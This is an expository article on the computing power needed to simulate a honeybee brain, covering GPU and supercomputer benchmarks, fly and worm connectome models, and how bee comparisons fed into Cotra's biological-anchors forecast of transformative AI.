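When a network is spread over many machines, they have to exchange spikes. On LineShine these messages averaged 357 bytes, but its network links need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Sent separately, the spikes would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way. They also used the time a spike takes to travel along a real nerve fibre. If a spike is not due for several steps, the computer can send it while the processors do other work. The simulation then ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast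 as with standard methods. Even so, it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the rated speed of the machines it used.

The machines must also stay synchronized. If one part of the brain is more active than the rest, the processors simulating it take longer and the others wait for them. These delays become more serious the faster the simulation runs. At 100 times real time, a step of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish within one microsecond, and a message takes half a microsecond to cross a modern network link.

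According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing power does. A bee's network largely avoids these limits because it fits in the memory of one GPU.

### Scaling the point-neuron runs to a bee

No one has published a timed run of a full bee-sized connectome, so its speed has to be estimated from these networks. A simple way is to treat it as 12.5 copies of the piece of cortex, which makes a million neurons. On the RTX 4090 this would take 12.5 × 0.27, or about 3.4 seconds per simulated second.

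That estimate is too pessimistic if bee neurons fire as rarely as Shor assumed. The copies would produce about 3 million spikes a second, compared with 300,000 in a bee at Shor's central rate. A single piece of cortex produces about 250,000 spikes a second, and each spike reaches roughly four times as many synapses as a bee's would. Even if the card spent its whole 0.27 seconds delivering those spikes, it should need only about 0.33 seconds to deliver a bee's.

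The card also has to update a million neurons at each step. At 20 bytes per neuron, reading and rewriting them 10,000 times moves 400 gigabytes, which takes about 0.4 seconds at the card's full memory speed. This brings the total to roughly 0.7 seconds, a little faster than real time. The RTX 5090 should be faster still, because its memory is nearly twice as fast. But a bee's neurons would be spread over 12 times as much memory as those in the piece of cortex, so delivering each spike could take longer than estimated here.

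The margin disappears if the neurons fire more often. At Collins's 10 spikes per second, a bee brain has 10 billion synaptic events per second. At the speed measured for the piece of cortex, the RTX 4090 would need almost 3 seconds to process one second of that activity. A real-time simulation would need several cards, or time steps longer than 0.1 milliseconds. In the theoretical budget, the same activity used a thousandth of one card's arithmetic capacity.

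Neuromorphic machines look somewhat better. The 35 FPGAs would take about 0.6 seconds to do twelve and a half times the work, even with the cortex's higher activity, if they had enough memory. At the density of the fly simulation, a billion connections would fill about 800 Loihi 2 chips. If traffic between the chips did not slow them down, they would take about 0.2 seconds with each neuron firing once every two seconds, and about 0.3 seconds with each firing once per second. As in the fly simulation, the connections could not change.

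The macaque run gives the least encouraging figure. It had about 24 times as many synapses as a bee brain, so dividing its time by 24 gives about 20 seconds of computing per simulated second for a bee. Storing the connections instead of regenerating them might reduce this to 4 seconds. The TITAN RTX would still run slower than real time, though it is a 2018 card.

### Scaling the compartmental runs to a bee

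The mouse cortex has nine times as many neurons as a bee's brain. A ninth of the machine could therefore simulate a bee's brain at the same speed, taking 32 seconds for each simulated second. If the simulation could use the whole machine equally efficiently, each simulated second would take about 3.6 seconds.

A bee brain probably would not run much faster on Fugaku, because the run used 145,728 of its computing nodes, or about 7 million cores, and each core already had only one or two neurons to simulate. With a bee brain, most cores would have none. To go much faster, the program would have to divide single neurons among several processors. A version of Neulite for GPUs now does this. According to a CNS 2026 conference abstract, it worked best with 16 parallel threads per neuron, and a desktop graphics card simulated 8,192 detailed neurons 16 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

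The gap between budget and measurement is even wider here than a single card's memory figures would suggest. For a bee with 1,000 compartments per neuron, the budget was 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 12 desktop cards. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse run reached 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 percent of what those nodes can do on the standard benchmark. Over 32 seconds, this comes to 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron for each simulated second, about 20 times the budget's figure. The budget counted only the basic Hodgkin-Huxley channels, whereas models of real cells usually include more kinds.

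Together, the extra arithmetic and the low efficiency multiply the hardware needed by about 1,200. Simulating a bee brain with neurons like these in real time would require a machine rated at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. El Capitan, rated at 1.8 × 10¹⁸, is just large enough if the program could spread the work over its GPUs as efficiently as it did over Fugaku's cores.

The fly simulation by Higuchi and colleagues suggests that less computing power might be enough. If it included all of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, a bee simulation would need about seven times as many cores, or 3.4 million, which is less than half of Fugaku's total. However, the team took its cell shapes from public databases, which in 2022 covered only part of the fly's brain. If the model had a fifth as many neurons, a bee simulation would need 17 million cores, more than twice what Fugaku has. The simulated fly was also at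 rest, and simulating a bee in flight would require delivering more spikes.

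## What fly and worm models reproduce, and what a bee model lacks

Many researchers think that simulating a brain as small as a bee's is now limited less by hardware than by not knowing what to run on it. The best evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Both have fewer neurons than a bee, and researchers have already mapped their wiring.

### The worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. Stephen Larson, one of the project's founders, thought that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*). Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models, which include the worm's body, reproduce specific behaviours.

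Larson explained why reproducing one behaviour is not enough. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forward, but the modeller has to retrain it to make the worm crawl backward. Even then, nobody knows whether the simulated worm reverses as often as a real one, or for the same reasons. OpenWorm also wants the activity inside its model to match measurements from living worms, so its goal is emulation.

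The shortage of recordings is only part of the problem. Almost all of the worm's neurons signal without spikes, which a standard point-neuron model cannot reproduce. Some neurons connect through gap junctions, direct electrical contacts that can make a network's behaviour nearly chaotic. Chemicals called neuromodulators can change how a whole circuit responds to the same input. Larson also tried, without success, to show that models could ignore temperature and acidity.

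OpenWorm therefore starts with neurons at roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley level plus some extra features, and plans to simplify them once the model works. Larson puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to leave something out. But each extra feature adds more values to measure, and a detailed model with many guessed values can be worse than a simple one.

Still, Larson accepted that the worm's 302 neurons might not do much computation that matters for its behaviour when Carlsmith pointed out that small artificial networks can learn to run and wrestle in simulated environments.

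### Are small nervous systems harder?

A small nervous system may be harder to model per neuron than a large one. The worm's example may therefore be less discouraging than it looks, even though a bee has more than 3,000 times as many neurons. The worm has only 302 neurons, so its genome can contain separate instructions for almost every one. A bee's genome has to use the same instructions for many of its million neurons, so sharing one model per cell type, as Seung proposed, saves much more work in a bee model.

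Counts of cell types fit this argument. The worm has about three neurons per type. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) gives 11,691 types for the 166,691 neurons of a male fly, or about 14 neurons per type. If a bee had as many types as the fly, each type would have about 85 neurons. In that case, a bee might be easier to model per neuron than the worm, but modellers would still have to study more than a hundred times as many types as in the worm.

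The argument is only suggestive, because much of the worm's genetic information may specify its wiring, which researchers already know, and many genes have nothing to do with differences between neurons.

### Turning the fly's wiring into a model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far wiring alone can go. They started from FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, and turned its 127,400 neurons into point neurons that all follow the same rules:

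dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, when a spike arrives

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The variable g is the input remaining from recent spikes, which fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ). The voltage responds to g more slowly, over about 20 milliseconds (T). When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

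The connection strength w is the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 millivolts, and is negative if the first neuron inhibits the second. Solving the equations shows that a single spike raises the voltage by at most 16 percent of w. A resting neuron therefore fires if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once, since 160 × 0.275 × 0.16 ≈ 7 millivolts, the rise it needs to fire.

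| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | electron-microscope images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | machine-learning predictions of its transmitter |
| Voltages, delays and time constants | earlier studies of flies, with the same values for every neuron |
| Effect of one synapse (0.275 millivolts) | fitted by the team, with the same size for every synapse |
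| Firing without any input | assumed to be zero |
| Cell shape, gap junctions, neuropeptides, learning | left out |

The team adjusted only one value, the effect of one synapse. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Bees extend theirs in a similar way, and much of the research on bee learning uses this reflex.

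The model then made predictions about neurons and tastes that the team had not used for fitting. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. It also predicted that one group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attractive, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. The team confirmed this in living flies.

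Shiu and colleagues also checked that the result depended on the fly's real wiring. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

### What the 91 percent measures

The team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 percent of them agreed. Most were yes-or-no predictions about feeding, such as whether activating a certain type of neuron would make the proboscis extend. The 91 percent figure is often quoted as the model's accuracy, but it does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or neural activity the model reproduces.

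The team tested the largest set of predictions by activating 106 cell types with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would trigger proboscis extension, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 also triggered extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting no effect every time would have been right for 87 percent of them all. The model's more impressive achievement was identifying 10 of the 14. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this test was 84 percent.

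The errors show what the model lacks. It failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom would trigger proboscis extension. Phantom appears to work by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, so the neurons it normally suppresses can fire. In the model, no neuron fires without input, so inhibiting the second neuron had no effect. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea, which appears to act through neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals and that the connectome doesn't show. Blocking an enzyme that Usnea needs to make them had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea.

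Some guesses mattered more than others. Making every synapse 30 percent weaker or stronger lowered the accuracy only to 85 or 88 percent. The model gives most transmitters a fixed effect, and the team had to assume that one of them, glutamate, inhibits neurons. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1 to 16 percent. Measuring which synapses excite and which inhibit may therefore be more urgent than measuring the exact strength of each.

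The model has succeeded only on short chains of neurons between a sense organ and a muscle. Shiu and colleagues say that its absolute firing rates are probably wrong, and that it may do poorly with precise timing and with circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulators. In *C. elegans*, too, wiring alone predicts poorly how activity spreads, partly because many signals travel outside the synapses.

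Other fly models don't treat all neurons as alike. One model of the fly's visual system gives each of 64 cell types its own values, and the modellers set its 734 adjustable numbers by training it on a visual task. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a simulated optic lobe accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different images. Seung, who helped lead FlyWire, sees such models as the start of a new field of "connectome-based brain simulation".

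### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and then ate. The company announced this as a brain upload. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a copy of the announcement, says the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". That matches the score in the test of 106 cell types, which covered a single movement of the proboscis.

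Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system more modestly. The team, which includes Philip Shiu, joined the 2024 brain model to the visual model and to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The combined system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
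2. The brain model computes how activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The realistic walking comes from the fourth step, because the controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies before they were connected to the brain model. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, while Eon used only a handful and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual system was active but had little influence on behaviour, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

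In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Without more details from Eon, he could not tell whether its model was any better. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to call the system "not a full blown copy of a fly".

### The male fly and the video games

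One weakness of Eon's fly was that FlyWire covers only the brain. The neurons that move the legs are in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so Eon had to bypass them. A newer connectome, of a male fly, includes both the brain and the nerve cord. HHMI Janelia announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (October 2025), and Berg, Beckett and colleagues gave the full account in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (September 2026).

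Within days, hobbyists had connected the new map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes one developer's attempt to train it to play Doom and another's version of Super Mario 64, in which Mario kept bumping into walls. In the Doom project, damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. A model can learn from this signal only if it has a rule for how dopamine changes synapses. The 2024 fly model has no such rule and treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal.

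In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song, failed on others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until the result looked right. Mineault liked these projects but thought in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

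A fly model that played Pong did not learn. Downes (2026) suggests in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* that perhaps no fly brain could learn the game. The failure is weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because nobody has shown that a living fly would do better.

Even when a model includes the nerve cord, somebody has to decide how it connects to the world. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a careful hobby project that runs all 166,700 neurons faster than real time on a consumer graphics card, taking images from a webcam and driving a small walking machine. The builder had to choose how to turn the images into nerve signals, and combined the output of the leg neurons on each side into a single motor speed. The machine has no muscles for the individual motor neurons to control.

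### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk using the connectome of a worm, which showed how misleading lifelike movement can be. They first posted their paper, *The digital sphinx*, about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and it appeared with reviews in August 2026.

The system used an artificial neural network to turn signals from the fly's body into input for a model of the worm's 302 neurons. A second artificial network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The worm model's connections and other values stayed fixed, while the team trained the two artificial networks by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program adjusts a network to earn more reward. The reward depended on how closely the simulated legs followed recordings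 of a real fly.

The resulting fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and the team had connected the fly's senses to the worm's neurons in a biologically meaningless way. All the learning took place in the artificial networks on either side of the worm's neurons, so realistic walking does not show that the brain in the middle is accurate.

Brunton and colleagues suggest that a random network could have replaced the worm's network. A fixed network with feedback turns its input into many different signals that change over time, and a trained network can often combine them into the output needed. Engineers use this method deliberately and call it reservoir computing. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that 300 neurons provide enough variety for the method to work.

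But the team did not test a random network, and one reviewer asked them to. The reviewers also pointed out that the worm's wiring might have helped. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the wiring could have provided the artificial network with a useful rhythm. The same method might fail for navigation by sight. Another reviewer asked how anyone would have known that the model was meaningless if its brain had come from a fly.

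A partial answer is to change the wiring and see whether the result gets worse, as Shiu and colleagues did when they shuffled the connection strengths. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for movement. They built a controller for a simulated fly from the wiring of a whole fly brain and trained it to move in several ways. This controller learned from fewer examples than controllers with other network structures, which suggests that the fly's wiring is useful for controlling a fly's body. But training changed how the network worked, so the finished controller need not work the way a fly's brain does.

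### What researchers would need to know about a bee

Nobody has published a complete honeybee connectome. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the male fly's map as the largest brain map to date. That map has about a sixth as many neurons as a bee's brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* calls the fruit fly the most complex animal for which a joint map of brain and nerve cord is currently within reach.

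A bee map looks expensive but possible. Reconstructing the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a bee would take about 260 years of labour, or five years for a team of about 50. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the original worm map. At $100 each, a million neurons would cost $100 million. Better software could lower this cost, and it could rise if bee neurons have longer or more tangled branches.

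The map would still leave out much of what a simulation needs.

| Missing information | Why a wiring map is not enough | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | it shows how many synapses there are, but not how much current each passes | much of what a bee has learned is probably stored there |
| Excitation or inhibition | researchers have to infer it from images, and software trained on flies may not work on bees | the wrong choice for one transmitter made the fly model much worse |
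| Behaviour of each cell type | it shows a cell's shape but not its ion channels | some insect neurons do not spike, and others fire without input |
| Gap junctions | the images used for the fly model did not show them | they carry signals that the model leaves out |
| Neuropeptides and hormones | they can act far from any synapse | hunger or arousal can change the response to the same taste |
| Learning rules | the map shows one moment in the animal's life | without them, the bee cannot learn where to find food |

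Modellers could borrow many of these values from flies, as Shiu and colleagues borrowed theirs from earlier fly studies. This is probably a good start for the brain regions the two insects share, but it is riskier for the mushroom bodies, where a bee has almost 70 times as many neurons. Mineault says that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour and looks similar from fly to fly. A foraging bee that has memorised the way to a patch of flowers depends more on connections that changed during its life.

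Mistakes in a bee model would also be harder to find. Shiu and colleagues tested 106 cell types using existing strains of flies, bred so that light activates only certain neurons. Breeding such strains is much harder with honeybees, because they live in colonies and only the queen normally produces daughters.

### How unknown values add to the computing cost

Modellers can estimate some of the missing values by running the simulation, comparing it with recordings from real bees, adjusting the values and running it again. This takes much more computation than a single run of a finished model:

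total simulated time = rounds of adjustment × runs per round × length of each run

Studying a finished model takes many runs. To find out which neurons the sugar response depends on, Shiu and colleagues silenced 200 neurons one at a time, at eight levels of stimulation. With their usual 30 repeats, that makes 48,000 runs, each simulating one second. At about five minutes per run, one processor thread would need about 4,000 hours. The graphics card in the hobby project, which simulates a slightly larger network at 1.46 times real time, could finish in about nine hours.

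Now suppose that a bee has 10,000 types of neuron, with five unknown values for each type, or 50,000 in all. The simplest method is to change each value slightly, run the model for 10 seconds of bee time and see whether it matches the recordings better. Suppose that the modellers need 1,000 rounds of this:

1,000 × 50,000 × 10 seconds = 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years

A desktop card that simulates a million point neurons in real time would therefore need 16 years for the fit, and a thousand such cards would need about six days. That many cards is well within reach of a large company or laboratory. Simulating detailed compartmental neurons in real time takes a machine about the size of El Capitan, and the same fit would occupy that supercomputer for 16 years. A level of detail that is practical for one run may require far too much computation when the model has to be fitted.

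The program can find the values much faster if it can calculate how the error depends on all of them at once. Engineers train artificial neural networks this way, and newer brain simulators support the method too. The table gives the time for 1,000 rounds on one machine that runs the model in real time, assuming each round takes as long as four ordinary runs.

| Values to fit | Length of each run | Changing one value at a time | Adjusting all values together |
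|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 seconds | 16 years | 11 hours |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 5,700 years | 170 days |
| 1 billion, one per synapse | 10 seconds | 320,000 years | 11 hours |

The hour-long runs represent fitting a learning rule, because the model must complete a whole training session before anyone can compare what it learned with what a bee learns.

The faster method calculates only approximate adjustments. A neuron either fires or does not, so a tiny change in a value often has no effect but sometimes has a large one. Programmers therefore replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments. The program also needs the state of the network at earlier steps. At 20 megabytes per step and 10,000 steps per second, a 10-second run would produce 2 terabytes of data. The program can reduce this by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the rest, but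 this takes more computing time.

Modellers also don't know in advance which features to include. To compare 100 combinations of neuron model and learning rule, they would have to repeat the whole fit for each one. For point neurons and short runs, the faster method would still take only about 46 days on one card.

The larger problem is the lack of recordings to fit a model to. Very different parameter values can produce the same activity, as in the crab's stomach circuit, so a close match does not show that the fitted values are right. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's values, and that no method yet captures single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. To choose between models that fit equally well, experimenters have to activate or silence particular neurons in living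 animals and see which model predicts the effect.

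## Matching what a bee can do without simulating its brain

A program can do some of the things a bee does without modeling its brain, just as a calculator can add without imitating a person. People debating AI risk began asking how much computing power this takes because forecasters were using comparisons with brains to estimate when AI would transform the world.

### Bees in a forecast about AI

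In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different, might arrive. The arrival date matters for safety because it determines how long people have to prepare. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises her method, known as biological anchors. Cotra took Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power and assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as large. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model and when somebody would be able to afford it. She put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

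Nobody could test this directly, because no model in 2020 was close to the size of a human brain. But by the same measure, large models from before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain. If the method was sound, they should have been about as capable as bees, and Cotra argued that computer vision models roughly were. She used small animals to rule out very large errors. The models of the time should have been far less capable than fruit flies if her estimates were ten billion times too low, and should have matched primates if they were ten billion times too high.

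### Simulating a brain and doing its tasks

As with the H100 chip, the computing power needed for a working simulation of a bee's brain is only an upper bound on what the bee's tasks require. We also can't infer how much computing power a simulation needs from a small program that recognises flowers.

Matching a bee's performance on a single task can take far less computation than simulating its brain. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, trained 20 bees on five colours that offered sugar water with different probabilities. The bees landed on the right colour faster than on the wrong one. The team then looked for the simplest model with the same decision-making abilities. Their model adds up noisy evidence for each option until a total reaches a threshold, which takes a few additions per step. It reproduced the pattern of choices without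 simulating a million neurons, and the team could map it onto known pathways in the insect brain.

### The bees in the maze

Shor, in the forum post signed guicost, tested Cotra's claim about bees on one of the hardest visual tasks she could find in bee research. The task came from Zhang and colleagues (2004), who trained bees to fly through a maze with three chambers. A bee first passed a sample picture, and from the second chamber it could see four more pictures on the back wall of the third, each with a tube in the middle. Only the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water.

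The training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape, and the correct choice was the picture identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They did equally well when all the pictures were new.

In the hardest test, the sample came from the training set but the four choices were new pictures, so the bee had to pick the one of the same kind. If she saw a landscape, for example, she had to choose a different landscape. The bees were again right about 60 percent of the time, although nobody had trained them to match by kind. When all four pictures were identical, they chose at random, which shows that they were not following the smell of the sugar.

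Shor suspects that poor eyesight caused most of the mistakes. She estimated that the bee saw each picture at about 20 by 20 pixels, which would explain why the bees did no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one of the same kind. But bees also move while they look. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision shows how spatiotemporal encoding*, modelled how this scanning can help bees recognise patterns, so a single still image may understate what they see.

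Bees may also solve a task more simply than experimenters think. In some experiments, bees had apparently learned the concepts "above" and "below". Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees doing such a task. They found that the bees inspected the parts of each pattern in a fixed order, which turned the task into a simple choice between shapes. A program that matched the bees' scores might therefore be solving a different problem from the one the bees solved.

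### Shor's comparison, step by step

For the machine, Shor chose a standard test in which a program sees one labelled example from each of five categories and then classifies a new image. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, close to her estimate for the bees. Published programs scored between about 70 and 90 percent. She picked the lowest scorer, a small neural network by Lee and colleagues (2019), because its score of 72.8 percent was closest to the bees'.

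The bees had four choices instead of five, so she estimated that they would have scored about 55 percent with a fifth. A simple check gives a similar figure. If the bees chose correctly 60 percent of the time and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong pictures, they chose the right picture 4.5 times as often as each wrong one. If that ratio held with a fourth wrong picture, they would score 4.5 ÷ 8.5, or 53 percent. The network still scores higher, but its categories may have been easier to tell apart than two kinds of flower.

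To estimate the network's computation, Shor scaled down a larger network with 18 layers and images 112 pixels wide:

5 × 10⁸ FLOP × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per image

Her own figure is 2 × 10⁷, because she typed 122 instead of 112. For the bee, she started from her central estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain and counted only the mushroom bodies, which she took to be a third of it:

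4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice

The five seconds are a guess. In each ten-minute test, ten bees made about two visits each, or one visit every 30 seconds overall, and a bee spent only part of that time choosing. On these figures, the bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the network.

The table shows how this ratio changes when one step changes and the others stay the same.

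| Step | Shor's value | Alternative | Bee's computation ÷ network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the whole brain | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 15 to 85,000 |
| Time per choice | 5 seconds | 1 to 30 seconds | 200 to 6,000 |
| Parts of the brain counted | a third | 90 percent, including the optic lobes | 2,700 |
| Share of the mushroom bodies used for the task | all | 0.3 to 10 percent | 3 to 100 |
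| Network's computation per image | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP | 10⁹ FLOP | 20 |
| Images the network processes per choice | 1 | 5 | 200 |

The optic lobes belong in the calculation because they process what the eyes see before it reaches the mushroom bodies. Carlsmith guesses that 0.3 to 10 percent of the human visual cortex works on recognising images, and Shor mentions this range as a possible guide to the mushroom bodies.

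The largest error is probably in the network's computation. Shor wrote that a direct count would be more accurate but that she didn't know how to do one. The network has four blocks of three main layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels, which are the separate maps of features that each layer computes. The image's width halves after each block. The number of multiplications in a layer is:

9 × channels in × channels out × pixels

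The last layer of the second block, for example, does 9 × 160 × 160 × 256, or about 59 million, multiplications. The whole network does about 520 million multiplications and as many additions, or about 10⁹ FLOP per image. Scaling down the larger network gave too low a figure because that network has fewer channels in most of its layers and shrinks the image to a quarter of its width before most of its computation.

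With this correction, the bee uses 20 times as much computation as the network, not 1,000 times. Shor also counted one image per choice, although the bee had to look at a sample and four alternatives. If the network has to process five images too, the ratio falls to 4. The estimate of the bee's computing power alone is uncertain by a factor of more than 5,000, so a ratio of 4 does not show which is more efficient. One commenter on the post reported that some standard techniques cut the network's computation at least tenfold with very little loss of accuracy.

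### A specialist and a generalist

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the network only classifies images, while a bee also uses her eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and has to fly and navigate. She may also be able to classify a wider range of images than the network can. And she may sometimes recognise the right picture but go elsewhere because she wants something else, so a bee who could classify 90 percent of the pictures correctly might choose the right tube only 60 percent of the time.

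Shor had raised the first problem herself and did not know how to correct for it. Shah guessed that the problems together accounted for a factor of about 50, which would reduce Shor's ratio from 1,000 to 20. If the ratio were 4 instead, the same factor would make the bee about 12 times as efficient as the network. Shah called his number a wild guess, but the objection is sound, because evolution would probably have produced a much smaller brain for an animal that only had to sort pictures.

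Bees also learn from far fewer examples, which researchers call sample efficiency. The bees in the maze had about 80 rewarded visits, or 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP at Shor's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice. Before the network could learn new categories from one example each, it had to train on around 40,000 labelled images from other categories. Training takes about three times as much computation per image as classifying, so one pass through these images takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 75 times the bee's total, and training normally takes many passes.

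This comparison is also unfair to the network because evolution has shaped the bee's brain for finding flowers. Experimenters can't remove that inherited advantage, even though they can control everything the network has seen. Still, the compute budget for a machine that learns as quickly as a bee should include training as well as classifying an image.

### Counting a model's size in bees

A more playful unit for AI models is "beepower", equal to one bee per billion parameters, because a bee supposedly has a billion synapses. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, comes to 175 bees.

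This is a reasonable comparison of size, because a parameter and a synapse both set how strongly one unit affects another, and both can be stored in a few bits. But the figure of a billion synapses per bee comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies by 7,000 synapses each, and 7,000 is a figure for human neurons. If the whole bee brain has 240 to 375 million synapses, as the fruit fly's wiring suggests, GPT-3 has as many parameters as 470 to 730 bees have synapses.

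Size also doesn't show how much computation a model does. An ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters does about two FLOP per parameter for each token:

8 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 FLOP = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

At one token per second, this 8-bee model uses about as much computing power as Shor's central estimate for a single bee. At the 17,000 tokens per second that Taalas reports for its chip, it uses the computing power of 20,000 bees with the same number of parameters.

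The comparison also ignores the computation inside neurons, which makes up most of Shor's estimate. It leaves out the amount of training too, and a small model that trains for longer can outperform a larger one. A parameter count also doesn't show what a model has learned, so a model with hundreds of bees' worth of parameters may have learned nothing about landing on a flower.

### What became of the forecast

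Shor's ratio suggested that a transformative model might need only a thousandth of the human brain's computing power, or 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶. Putting the lower range into Cotra's model moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Because Shor was unsure of her result, she recommended moving the date only to 2045. Shah's factor of 20 led him to a similar date. AI has since progressed much faster than the model predicted, so these dates are outdated.

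In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the method in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right to expect growth in computing to drive progress, and that her main mistake was to underestimate improvements in algorithms. She had based her estimate of those improvements mostly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on it than on the rest. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation and how efficiently programs use it, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Putting the measured growth rates into a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

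This also shows why the bee comparison affected the forecast date less than it seemed to. Alexander puts the gap the forecast had to cross at about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12. At the faster rate, Shor's factor of 1,000 shifts the date by less than three years, and Shah's factor of 20 shifts it by about 15 months.

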